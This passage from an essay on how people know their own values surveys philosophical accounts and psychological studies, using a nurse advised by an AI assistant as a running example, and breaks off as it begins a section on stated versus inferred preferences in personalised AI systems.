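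Antonia Peacocke tries to avoid this problem. She thinks people can intentionally set out to judge *whether* there will be a third world war, although they can't intentionally judge *that* there will be one. Because a person knows she is trying to reach a judgement, she can recognise the answer that comes to mind as her judgement. Campbell and Greenberg reply with a person who concludes that war is coming and then thinks, in horror, that surely it isn't. Both thoughts occur while she is considering the question, but she knows that only the first is a judgement. If she knows this because she judges intentionally, the claim is too strong again. If judgements simply appear to her as judgements, her agency doesn't help explain how she knows.

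Boyle's earlier work treats believing as a special kind of agency, in which a person sustains a belief by self-consciously endorsing it. Campbell and Greenberg grant that such endorsement might explain how people know their beliefs, but they argue that the explanation would work whether or not one calls it agency. A defender could say that endorsing a claim is agency by definition. Campbell and Greenberg answer that many philosophers think belief depends on endorsement but deny that believing is agency, and that these philosophers aren't confused, even if they are mistaken.

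They don't present this argument as conclusive, and they too reject the view that people are spectators of their own minds. They suggest that some states are neither active nor passive. A man grieves for his dog without having decided to, but unlike a headache, his grief is part of his point of view on the world, and he can answer if someone asks why he feels so bad about a dog.

This suggestion seems to suit values even better than beliefs. The woman who has loved her garden for forty years never decided to love it, but she can say what she loves about it. Part of valuing is ordinary intentional action, as when the nurse stays late because a patient is frightened. She knows without observation that she is staying late, but knowing this isn't enough for her to know how much she cares. If Campbell and Greenberg are right, Kloosterboer's first argument may show that a person needs a point of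 view to interpret her feelings, but Kloosterboer would need more to establish her further conclusion that agency is central to knowing one's values.

### The fear of becoming a spectator

Andreotta (2022), in *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show*, defends agentialism against Gertler with what he calls the self-estrangement argument. He argues that if people could learn about the attitudes they hold for reasons only in the way empiricists describe, they would be estranged from those attitudes, as though watching films of their own inner lives. People aren't usually estranged in this way, so he concludes that empiricism is false. He also argues that Gertler's response doesn't remove the problem.

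Andreotta sensibly limits the argument. He accepts that people are sometimes estranged from their attitudes and that beliefs can be hard to change. He rejects Cassam's assumption that agentialists must think of people as ideally rational, because a person can hold an attitude for bad reasons. He also doesn't think all self-knowledge needs the same explanation, so he can leave sensations to another theory.

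The argument works only if people become estranged from an attitude because of how they *learn* of it. Gertler's example of the jurors suggests that estrangement depends instead on how the attitude responds to reasons. To decide between these explanations, we would want an example of someone whose attitude responds directly to her reasons but who is estranged from it simply because she learned of it from evidence. Such an example is hard to think of, and Katherine does not seem to be one. She learns of her desire from her daydreams, but she does not seem estranged from it, since she is soon hopeful and making plans.

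Andreotta's argument is more plausible if it is about someone who could *never* know her attitudes except by observing herself. She would be like Moran's man in therapy, who can't take his own words at face value. But her case doesn't show that a person can't learn of a particular value from evidence and then recognise it as her own.

### What the nurse's record leaves open

On these arguments, the nurse's record could show that her yes was empty only if that record fell below Kloosterboer's threshold. A different record could show that she values patient care even if she denies it. Suppose she said that nursing was only a job, but lay awake over her patients and argued with managers on their behalf. Her colleagues would have good reason to think she was wrong about herself, and she could come to agree with them based on the same evidence.

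Her record is somewhere in between, and the AI assistant has only the part that concerns jobs and overtime. It can't tell from this whether she left bedside work because she had stopped caring about it, or left against her own values because the pay was better. If she is ashamed of the job moves, they were probably lapses. If she thinks a nurse owes her patients good care during her shifts and nothing more, they may not have been lapses. She might be wrong about why she moved, and her colleagues might think her standard too convenient. But the assistant would still have to ask her, because her view of what she owes her patients is part of what it is trying to find out.

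## Views that give both deliberation and observation a part

If the assistant needs both the nurse's record and her own view of what she owes her patients, a theory of self-knowledge should explain how the two fit together. They may concern different attitudes that the word "value" covers, one that a person knows by making up her mind and one that she knows by noticing how she lives.

### Two attitudes with one name

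Akeel Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, distinguishes two senses of the word "desire". A man's desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or a commitment, which is something he thinks he ought to do. If he has both, Bilgrami counts two desires. If the man never smokes when he easily could, he probably doesn't have the urge. But he can repeatedly fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, as long as he would accept criticism for his failures and try to do better.

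Bilgrami argues that anyone who believes she has a commitment is right. He imagines someone who sincerely says she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is anxious about it. The obvious diagnosis is that she is wrong about what she believes. Bilgrami thinks instead that she has two conflicting beliefs. She is committed to the belief that she is healthy, and she also has a belief that she is ill, which shows in her behaviour and which she doesn't know about. Her anxious behaviour is a failure to live up to her commitment and doesn't show that she lacks it. He supports this with an argument about sincerity:

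1. When a person says she has a commitment, her words express a belief about herself only if she is sincere.
2. She is sincere only if she is prepared, should she notice that she is falling short, to accept criticism and try to do better.
3. Being prepared to do this is also what it takes to have the commitment.
4. So anyone who sincerely says that she has a commitment does have it.

The second step is doubtful, because people usually call a speaker sincere if he believes what he says. Suppose a manager says and believes that he is committed to treating his staff equally, but angrily dismisses figures on whom he has promoted. He wasn't lying, but he wasn't prepared to accept criticism either. Bilgrami would have to say that the manager never really believed he was committed, which makes the mistake impossible by definition. How someone would take criticism also seems to be a fact about his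 dispositions, and Bilgrami allows that dispositions of this kind may be involved in commitment. The manager could therefore be wrong about his own dispositions and find this out from evidence.

Bilgrami argues that a commitment is not just a complicated disposition, adapting an argument from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The nurse could know everything about how she is disposed to act and still sensibly ask whether she ought to act that way. If commitments were dispositions by definition, her question would make no more sense than asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Commitments might still turn out to be dispositions, as water turned out to be H2O. But someone who denied this would be uninformed, not inconsistent, so Bilgrami thinks the word "commitment" must have a meaning of its own, and anyone who explains that meaning in terms of dispositions faces Moore's question again. This is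 a good reason to think that the nurse can't learn from her dispositions what to care about, but a weaker reason to think that she can't learn from them what she does care about, and Schwitzgebel would say that she can.

In *Précis*, Annalisa Coliva (2018) also distinguishes commitments from dispositions, and defends pluralism, the view that people know their own minds in several different ways. She thinks philosophers tend to find a theory that works for some mental states and then stretch it to cover the rest, as Cassam does with inference. On her account, adults can form a commitment by judging that something would be good to have or do, or simply by ascribing the commitment to themselves. Someone who concludes her deliberation with "I intend to go" may be forming the intention by making the statement, rather than reporting one she already had, and in that case the statement can't be false.

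Coliva thinks people know their dispositions in more ordinary ways. They can infer them from their behaviour and feelings, imagine how they would react in a situation, perhaps with help from a novel or a film, or take someone else's word. None of these gives a person special authority. She has to rely on memory even for a commitment she made last year. Coliva's example is a wife who says, "I believe that my husband is unfaithful to me, but he is not." This would be absurd if both halves expressed commitments. But the wife may have noticed herself checking his pockets, say, and inferred that she is disposed to distrust him, while his loyal conduct has convinced her that he is faithful.

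In these terms, Martin is committed to his family but lacks most of the matching dispositions, while Rafael has the dispositions of a football fan without the commitment. The distinction seems to avoid Moran's objection to Georges Rey, that Rey's two kinds of attitude would no longer conflict. On Bilgrami's view, being committed partly involves trying to develop matching dispositions, so the nurse would have a conflict to resolve if she avowed one thing and did another.

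But valuing normally involves both attitudes, and someone who asks the nurse whether she values patient care usually wants to know whether the two go together. Coliva had already restricted her account to a small class of mental states in *Self-knowledge and commitments* (2009). The nurse can't become sorry for a patient just by saying that she is, so her answer can create at most the part of valuing that consists in commitment. Coliva also accepts that if someone's behaviour systematically contradicts what she says about herself, her words may stop meaning anything, which suggests that even a commitment depends partly on what the person does afterwards.

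### The vegan who keeps lapsing

Zoe has decided to be a vegan. She knows that regularly making herself a vegan lunch would stop her from going to the nearest restaurant for her favourite steak burger, but she keeps putting it off. She also changes her mind whenever she wants to go out with non-vegan friends, which is often. After enough lapses, she wonders whether she ever made a commitment or only wanted to look virtuous. Tapınç (2025), in *Knowing Your Commitments in Action*, argues that she can't answer this by remembering her decision and has to consider what she has done about it.

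The philosopher Sarah Paul holds that people usually know what they intend by deciding to do it, and that a later change of mind doesn't show that they never intended it. Tapınç agrees about ordinary intentions. Someone who sets out to buy crisps and comes home with yogurt did intend to buy crisps. But Tapınç defines a commitment as a decision made with the understanding that one will be tempted to abandon it, and with the aim of doing what it takes to resist. Paul discusses Anna Karenina, who decides to break with her lover, Vronsky, and then changes her mind when she gets a chance to see him. Paul finds no clear reason to deny that Anna meant to end the affair. Tapınç replies that Anna could have foreseen the temptation and took no steps against it, which is evidence that she wasn't committed to ending the affair.

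Tapınç doesn't treat every lapse as evidence against a commitment. Someone who misses her own talk because of a panic attack may be fully committed to giving it, although if she is committed to public speaking and the attacks continue, one would expect her to try therapy or more practice. A commitment comes into doubt when a person regularly gives in to temptations that she could have foreseen and prevented. Effort also matters more than success. Someone who organises students to build houses in a poor area might make it poorer by taking work from local builders. Tapınç thinks this person is still committed to helping the poor if the attempts are serious and consistent, though a committed person would normally notice the harm and change course.

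Other people can observe much of this evidence, so Tapınç concludes that Zoe has no privileged way of knowing whether she is committed. But she does more than observe her own conduct. She chose to be a vegan, and if she regrets her lapses, she is taking responsibility for that choice. She can also supply the missing evidence by making lunch tonight and keeping it up.

Bilgrami and Kloosterboer might both say that Zoe is committed and keeps failing. Bilgrami thinks a commitment can survive frequent failure, and Kloosterboer thinks it ends only when a person has more or less stopped caring. Tapınç would say that Zoe probably isn't committed. Bilgrami and Tapınç disagree less than it appears, because Bilgrami also requires Zoe to be prepared to try harder, and that is hard to believe if she apologises after every burger but never buys any lentils. They seem to disagree mainly about how much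 trying is enough, and neither offers a way to measure it.

Tapınç's view is least convincing about new commitments. Tapınç holds that people can't know they are committed until they have enough evidence that they will reliably act on the commitment, and that at first there may be no fact about whether they are committed. A woman who married yesterday would then not know whether she was committed to her husband. It seems more natural to say that she knows she has committed herself but not how well she will keep to it. Tapınç's examples also tend to have fairly clear standards. Runners broadly agree on how to train for a marathon, but there is no comparable standard for valuing one's patients. As with Joan's marriage, the person herself has some say in what the value requires.

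*Knowing oneself in action* (2024), a Boston University dissertation, argues against relying on either observation or deliberation alone. If people learn about themselves only by observing how they think and act, they may know what they are like and not care. If they rely only on their judgements and decisions, they may be irresponsible, because they credit themselves with commitments on too little evidence. The dissertation concludes that people need to care about their beliefs and actions and also check whether their actions fit the commitments they think they have.

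The charge of indifference seems to be mainly about character. A man might cheerfully tell his friends that he apparently values status more than he values them, and leave it at that. His friends would have good reason to be annoyed, but he might be right about himself. The charge of irresponsibility is a more serious objection to a theory of knowledge, because if Zoe relies on her decision alone, she may be wrong about whether she is committed. Moran could reply that her decision was never meant to be evidence. That reply is fair if she only says what she is going to do, but not if she tells a friend that she is now a committed vegan and the friend plans a month of dinners around it.

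### The dancer's attention

Zoe could try to avoid both faults by deciding first and then checking her record, but she would be switching between two attitudes to herself. In 2023 Corbí argued that a single attitude is enough for both deciding and checking. He thinks Moran and Cassam both wrongly assume that anyone who learns about herself from evidence must be viewing herself as a detached onlooker would.

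Corbí compares an unimaginative dancer, who moves according to rules, with a graceful one. The graceful dancer listens to the music, notices the feelings and bodily sensations it produces in her, and lets these guide her movements. She is responding to evidence, and she can get it wrong, since some ways of moving don't suit the music. But she doesn't stand back from her feelings to find out what they are, and she would stop dancing well if she did.

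One could object that this kind of attention isn't special to self-knowledge, since a woman may also sense that a friend is sad by noticing how the friend's gestures affect her. Corbí replies that the dancer's attention changes her own response but not the music. As she notices how a passage affects her, she lets herself go with it, and her response becomes clearer and more definite. Nobody else, however perceptive, can shape her response in this way.

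This helps with someone like Martin, who can't reason himself out of his boredom at home. He could pay closer attention during the evening. He might notice that he is bored when he is half reading his messages, but not when his daughter is explaining a goal she scored. If he then puts the phone away and follows her story, he is both learning what he cares about and starting to care more, and it would be artificial to separate the two.

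Corbí also argues that detached self-knowledge can't explain how people overcome their intellectual vices. Cassam recommends, for example, that closed-minded people make themselves think hard about opinions they disagree with. Corbí doubts that this could change people who approached the evidence as onlookers, because he thinks what they learned that way wouldn't motivate them. But he seems to overlook the motives people already have. A man who wants to be fair may learn from a colleague's tally that he interrupts women more than he interrupts men, and start interrupting them less. The tally is about as detached as evidence can be, but his desire to be fair motivates him to act on it.

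It is also hard to tell good attention from bad. Corbí admits that there is no safe way to do this, since an arrogant person's arrogance will affect what they notice. He suggests that if a person changes as a result of attending to herself, this is some evidence that she has understood herself, and that if she doesn't change, she has reason to look again. But people can also change because they have misunderstood themselves. A student with an inspiring teacher may become convinced that every twinge of restlessness is a longing to paint, and give up medicine. She has changed, and for a year or two she may feel that she has discovered who she is. To find out whether she was right, she would probably have to consider how she lives after the teacher has gone.

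### Values worked out in conversation

The student might have avoided her mistake if she had talked to a few more people. John Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, thinks people depend on this kind of help nearly all the time. He begins with research on elections, in which the candidate listed first on the ballot may gain several percentage points. No voter would give that position as a reason for their choice. So if people count as responsible agents only when they reflect accurately on why they act, we can rarely be confident that anyone is responsible for anything.

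Doris therefore drops the requirement of accuracy. In his view, a person is responsible for an action when it expresses her values. He defines values as desires that have a lasting influence on a person, that she lets determine her plans, and that she would be willing to use to justify those plans. She may not know that she has them. For example, a man may hurt someone's feelings while thinking that he is only being honest, when he really wanted to be cruel. Doris thinks the man is responsible, because he acted on something that mattered to him.

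Self-ignorance can even help people live by their values. In one study that Doris cites, married people put their chance of divorce at 10 per cent on average, and the most common answer was zero. Researchers' estimates are often between 40 and 60 per cent. Doris suggests that couples who overestimate their control over their marriage may be more willing to work on it, for instance by going to counselling, which often helps. A man who tells everyone that he keeps his promises may also keep more of them because he has said so, even if he wasn't especially reliable before.

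Doris thinks conversation matters because it holds people to the stories they tell. When someone explains what she has done, others may accept or question her explanation, and they will expect her later behaviour to fit it. Over time, this shapes how she lives. Doris sums this up as "agents are negotiations". Other people can also help her find out what she values. A friend may point out that she is often miserable after a day at her "dream job", or a former partner may remark that she seems happier with someone new. Doris thinks one can seldom identify a value from a single action or statement, and that confidence comes from a pattern of thoughts, explanations and behaviour over a long period.

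In *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, Vargas (2018) asks why we should expect the explanations people give to express their values. Someone who is late for dinner may give whatever excuse will end the questions, and this may reveal only which excuses her friends accept. Vargas also wonders whether Doris thinks that people's values are partly constructed by those around them. If so, it isn't clear why those values still count as the person's own.

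Doris can answer the point about excuses by appealing to the longer pattern, since an excuse made up for one evening won't keep turning up in how someone lives. Vargas's worry about ownership is harder to answer, because social pressure can also last for years. If everyone on the nurse's ward says that patients come first, she may have said so for eleven years, criticised colleagues who seemed to disagree, and stayed late when others were watching. This fairly steady pattern might show only what the ward expected of her. It would help to know what she did on night shifts with nobody around, or whether she still talked this way after moving to a hospital where people joked about patients. Doris's theory can use such evidence, but it doesn't explain how much influence other people can have before a value stops being hers.

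Doris also explains how people live by their values better than he explains how they know them. He notes that clients in therapy tend to do better when they get on well with the therapist, and suggests that even a client who mostly talks about sport may benefit. Such a client might become less anxious, as he wanted, without learning anything about what he values.

### Reports made midway

A person may also give an inaccurate answer because she is still acquiring the value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) calls someone an "aspirant" when she is working to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, as a person might when taking up a religion or a new career. The aspirant understands part of her reason for doing this now, but she will fully understand the rest only if she becomes the person she is trying to be.

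If someone asks an aspirant whether she has the value, neither yes nor no is quite right. Callard thinks she is in conflict between the new outlook and the one she is trying to leave behind, and that she neither identifies with the new one nor feels alienated from it. She may have concluded that she ought to have the value, but on Callard's view that judgement doesn't amount to valuing. A man who has been going to synagogue for six months would be more accurate if he said that he is trying to value prayer than if he said that he does or doesn't value it. If he says he does, he may be describing what he hopes to feel, and if he says he doesn't, he leaves out the fact that he gets up early every Saturday to try.

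The reasons he gives need similar care. If he says he goes for the company, this may be true but still give a poor idea of what he is doing. A friend who took it at face value might suggest a bowling club, since that would also provide company. His answer covers only the part of his reason that he can already put into words, and in ten years he may find it embarrassingly incomplete.

Nobody can be sure at six months that there is more to come. Callard thinks we can judge whether an aspirant's present desires succeed only by referring to the person he is trying to become, who doesn't exist yet. If he gives up after a year, that person will never exist. He may then say that he never really valued prayer, or that he was beginning to and lost heart, and we can't tell from his report at six months which is true.

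## Psychological evidence on how well people know their own values

Psychologists who study self-knowledge compare people's reports with things they can measure now, such as their choices, their conduct, their friends' opinions of them or what they said a few minutes earlier. They can't check what a man says about prayer after six months at synagogue against the person he may become in ten years. People appear to know themselves much better in some studies than in others, depending a good deal on what the researchers asked about and what they treated as the right answer.

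### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the interviewer asked.

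Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people explain why they did something, they usually don't remember how they came to do it. They judge what would plausibly make someone do such a thing, much as they would for a stranger. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would later meet. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgment.

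For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects (1 is a perfect match), but the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the women's correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

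The experiment could not show whether any particular woman was right about what had influenced her, because the "actual effects" were differences between the average ratings of groups who had read different files. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion raises a problem for Lawlor, whose Katherine works out that she wants a second child by asking what is causing her daydreams. If they are right, Katherine may be choosing the cause that people generally give for a mother's daydreams about babies. But they doubt only people's knowledge of causes, and grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their evidence therefore gives the nurse little reason to doubt that she cares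 about her patients, but more reason to doubt her explanation of why she changed jobs.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people were much better informed about themselves. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Then they reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate the weight each attribute had carried, and compared these weights with the reported ones. They ran the experiment twice with homes and once with films, with about 240 Americans each time. The people choosing films had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

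The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants were less accurate at describing their method, such as whether they had gone by a single attribute or treated several as equally important. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists expected an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

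Some of this success came easily, because about half of the people choosing homes went by one attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

Participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues showed each of about 420 observers all the choices one participant had made and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants knew something about their own weights that observers didn't infer from the choices alone.

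Morris and colleagues think participants probably used introspection, meaning direct awareness of how they were choosing. Participants could instead have relied on general beliefs about themselves, such as "I'd hate a small home". But people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging. Both findings count at least somewhat against this alternative.

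The experiment is good evidence that people can have first-person authority about their choices, but it doesn't show where that authority comes from. It doesn't count against Cassam, who could say that participants inferred their weights from inner evidence the observers never had, such as a twinge of dismay at a bad kitchen. A defender of the deliberative view could also claim part of the result, since someone who resolves to go by size alone knows this in the way she knows her other intentions.

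Individuals' accuracy also varied, from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about how reflective and insightful they were, but the answers didn't predict their accuracy. If the same is true of values, a person's confidence that she knows herself is a poor reason to trust her report of what she values.

Farber (2026) reached a far less favourable result in a student thesis on food. He asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes and then to rank the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute estimated to have mattered most in their choices, and picking at random would have produced about 11 per cent. However, Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number. With 27, some of the mismatches may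 come from errors in estimating what drove people's choices, rather than from people's ignorance of it.

How much someone cares about kitchens when choosing a home is also very different from what they value in life. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and described each home in a neat table. The nurse changed jobs three times over several years, and nobody asked her to watch how she decided. She would also prefer some answers to others. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may want to stay ignorant of social biases that affect their choices, and a nurse may similarly not want to know how much pay influenced her. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, think people lack self-knowledge more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they are motivated not to know. That may be true in general,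 but motives seem likely to matter more when people judge what they value than when they judge how much they care about kitchens.

### Whether people act on the values they report

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used theory that sorts values into ten broad kinds, such as power, tradition and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Researchers ask people how important each value is to them and then look at how often those people act in ways that would express it.

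In three studies, Bardi and Schwartz (2003, *Values and Behavior*) found that some values are more strongly related than others to the behaviour that expresses them. The relation was strong for tradition and stimulation (the value of excitement and novelty), moderate for hedonism, power, self-direction and universalism (which includes concern for equality and for nature), and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

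People may still be right about how benevolent they are. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide the connection. Other people expect everyone to help a sick relative, so even people who care little about helping do it, whereas nobody expects a person to take risks for the thrill of it. If this is right, conduct is a particularly poor guide to the kind of value the nurse avowed. A nurse who felt nothing for her patients would still answer their bells to keep her job.

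Later research confirms that values and behaviour are related, but not much more strongly than earlier work suggested. Schwartz and Butenko (2014), in *Values and behavior*, tested a refined list of 19 values in Russia. For 18 of them, the behaviour most closely related to the value was the one the researchers had chosen in advance to express it. Using data from 176,216 people in 78 countries, *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) found that people whose values and traits are focused on others generally help more and do less harm. A meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, also relates values to both helpful and antisocial conduct. But Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, note that these relations are usually weak to moderate. They propose that a value is more closely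 related to behaviour among people who consider it very important. In that case, an average over everyone would understate how consistently the most committed people act on the values they report.

Many of these studies, however, rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* points out that values match these accounts better than they match actual behaviour or other people's reports of it, partly because people want to appear consistent. A man who thinks of himself as generous may rate generosity as important and also overestimate how often he gives.

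Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, reduced the problem of faulty memory by questioning 374 people seven times a day for a week. In 9,416 reports, participants said what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. The researchers distinguish what is important to a person in general from what is important to her at a particular moment. On their view, someone who values benevolence is especially sensitive to occasions for acting benevolently, but doesn't act that way all the time. A week with few such occasions would therefore provide little evidence of how benevolent she is.

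The same behaviour can express opposite values in different people. One nurse may volunteer for an extra shift because the ward is short-staffed, and another because she wants the money. If a study averages over both, volunteering will seem unrelated to values, even though each nurse may be knowingly acting on hers.

### Ethics professors at dinner

If thinking carefully about what is good told people what they care about, ethics professors ought to know their own values well. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed 198 of them in five US states, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) reports that 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the non-philosophers. Later in the survey,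 37 per cent of the ethicists and about 38 per cent of the whole sample said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

The results for charity were similar. The ethicists thought a typical professor should give 7 per cent of their income, while the other two groups said 5 per cent. The ethicists reported giving 4 per cent, the same as the professors outside philosophy. Across their research, Schwitzgebel and Rust looked at many kinds of conduct, including voting, answering students' emails and stealing library books, and ethicists as a group did not behave better than other professors on any of the main measures.

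These figures compare groups, so we can't tell from them how many individuals ate meat despite thinking it wrong. Every ethicist who had meat for dinner could have been among the 40 per cent who saw nothing wrong with it. But if their opinions strongly influenced what they ate, one would expect a group so much more opposed to meat to eat noticeably less of it.

The survey is evidence against using the question "Is it valuable?" to find out what one values. An ethicist who did so might conclude that she cared a good deal about animals, even though she ate much the same food as everyone else. The survey is weaker evidence that ethicists don't know their own values, because they reported what they thought was right and what they had done, not what they cared about. Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people, like his professor with the cheeseburger, aim only to match their peers. An ethicist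 who knows she has this aim may be complacent without being ignorant of what she values.

### Who knows a person best

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire predicts that people should be better judges of their own traits when these are hard to see from outside, like anxiety, and that others should be better judges of traits that people badly want to have, like intelligence. She had 165 participants rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. Then she gave the participants a series of behavioural tests. As she predicted, people were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. Everyone did about equally well on traits related to extraversion, which are easy to see and less flattering.

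On this model, people may be better or worse than others at judging their own values. Only the nurse knows whether she lies awake worrying about a patient, which should make her the better judge of how much she cares. But nurses want to be caring, so her colleagues may judge how much she cares more accurately than she does. The model therefore gives some support to Cassam's idea that Katherine's friend could understand her better than she does herself, and to Schwitzgebel's suspicion of flattering self-reports. We can't tell from the model which consideration is stronger in a particular case.

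Vazire could check ratings of intelligence against a test, but no comparable test exists for how much someone values her patients, so researchers who study values often have to ask whether a person and her friends agree. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five personality traits* (2014), Dobewall and colleagues found that people who knew someone well agreed substantially with that person's own ratings of their values, even though values are harder to observe than many personality traits.

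This makes it unlikely that people's reports of their values are mostly invented on the spot. But friends can agree with a person because they have listened to her. If the nurse has said for eleven years that patients come first, her friends may just believe her. People's values are also fairly similar. *The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (2018) describes research in more than 56 countries in which people, on average, ranked benevolence most important and power among the least important. A stranger who guessed this typical ranking would match many people quite well. Friends show more insight if they can tell that one person cares about power more than most people do.

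### Defending an answer one never gave

If people know their values by taking a stand on them, they should notice when someone credits them with the opposite stand. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested something close to this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements in a survey on a clipboard. When participants turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a strip with some of the statements on it and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had said, for example, that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism now seemed to have said that this should be permitted.

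The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers, including two reversed in this way. Sixty-nine per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once.

The observational view can easily explain this. People saw a mark in their own handwriting, took it as evidence of what they thought, and found reasons that fitted. This ordinary inference went wrong because the evidence was false. Moran would have more trouble explaining the result if he thought every survey answer was an avowal. But he could reply that many participants had probably never made up their minds about government surveillance and did so only while explaining the answer in front of them. Gertler's Lucy, who talks herself into doubting that she will marry, shows how easily this can happen. A few participants may also have noticed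 the change but not mentioned it out of politeness.

People also seem likely to hold opinions about surveillance more loosely than their values. If someone altered the nurse's form to say that she didn't care about her patients, she would almost certainly object. But she might not notice if her rating of patient care had changed from slightly above income to slightly below it, which is the comparison the AI assistant asked her about.

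### What to compare a report with

Suppose an ethics professor says she values animal welfare, and researchers find that she ate beef on Tuesday. As in Kloosterboer's examples, the mismatch could reflect ignorance, weakness or a change of mind, and a single correlation between values and behaviour can't show which. Anyone who treats the beef as proof that her report was false assumes that conduct is the standard for what she values.

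Every study needs something to stand in for the person's real values, and this is a problem in each case. Morris and colleagues used the weights that best fitted people's choices, and acknowledge that their models assume people weighed things the same way throughout. Hall and colleagues used people's first answers, although a person with no settled opinion may have made up the first answer as readily as the second. Schwartz and Butenko used behaviour to check whether their questionnaire measured values properly. They treat a good match as a sign that the questionnaire works, while a sceptic might treat a bad match as a sign that people don't know themselves. The correlation alone can't show whether a mismatch comes from a faulty questionnaire or from poor self-knowledge.

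It is also hard to say which behaviour should count. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes research by the psychologist Gregory Maio, who reported that social groups may express the same value in different ways. Turkish people, for example, attach as much importance to equality as people in other countries do, but less to equality between men and women. A researcher who measured Turkish people's commitment to equality by how couples share housework would conclude that many were wrong about their values, but they might reply that they had meant equality before the law.

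*How Do Values Affect Behavior?* proposes that the effect of values on behaviour depends on accessibility, interpretation and control. Each could also explain why people's behaviour doesn't match the values they report, even when they are right about what they value. The nurse's concern for patients may not come to mind while she is comparing salaries. She may see the management post as a way to help more patients, or the hospital's rota may give her little say in how long she spends with them.

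People's judgements about which side of a person is the real one depend heavily on their own values, so researchers can't easily use such judgements to get round these difficulties. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that observers were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good. In one experiment, a man named Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to say that the attraction belonged to his true self. In another version, Mark believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples, and liberals were more inclined to say that his belief belonged to his true self. So observers weren't following a general rule that feelings are deeper than beliefs, or the reverse.

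This finding is a problem for anyone who wants other people to correct a person's account of her values. Friends who tell the nurse that deep down she cares about her patients may know her well, or they may just think that a good nurse should care about her patients.

A better study would follow the same people for years and record their feelings as well as their conduct. If the nurse didn't know what she valued, her record should surprise her. If she was acting against her values, she should have shown signs of regret before she saw the record. If she changed her mind, her earlier conduct and feelings should fit what she said at the time. None of these signs is decisive, since she might be embarrassed and pretend to have known all along. Seeing the record could also change the values being tested, because she might decide to go back to the ward and come to care more about her patients.

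## What AI systems learn from stated values and from observed choices

The assistant that helps the nurse can use both what she says about herself and what she has done. Economists call the preferences people report their stated preferences, and the ones inferred from their choices their revealed preferences. Personalised AI systems use both. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour and context. A user might write in her settings that she wants short answers, or the system might infer this preference because she keeps cutting long ones off.

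### What each input assumes

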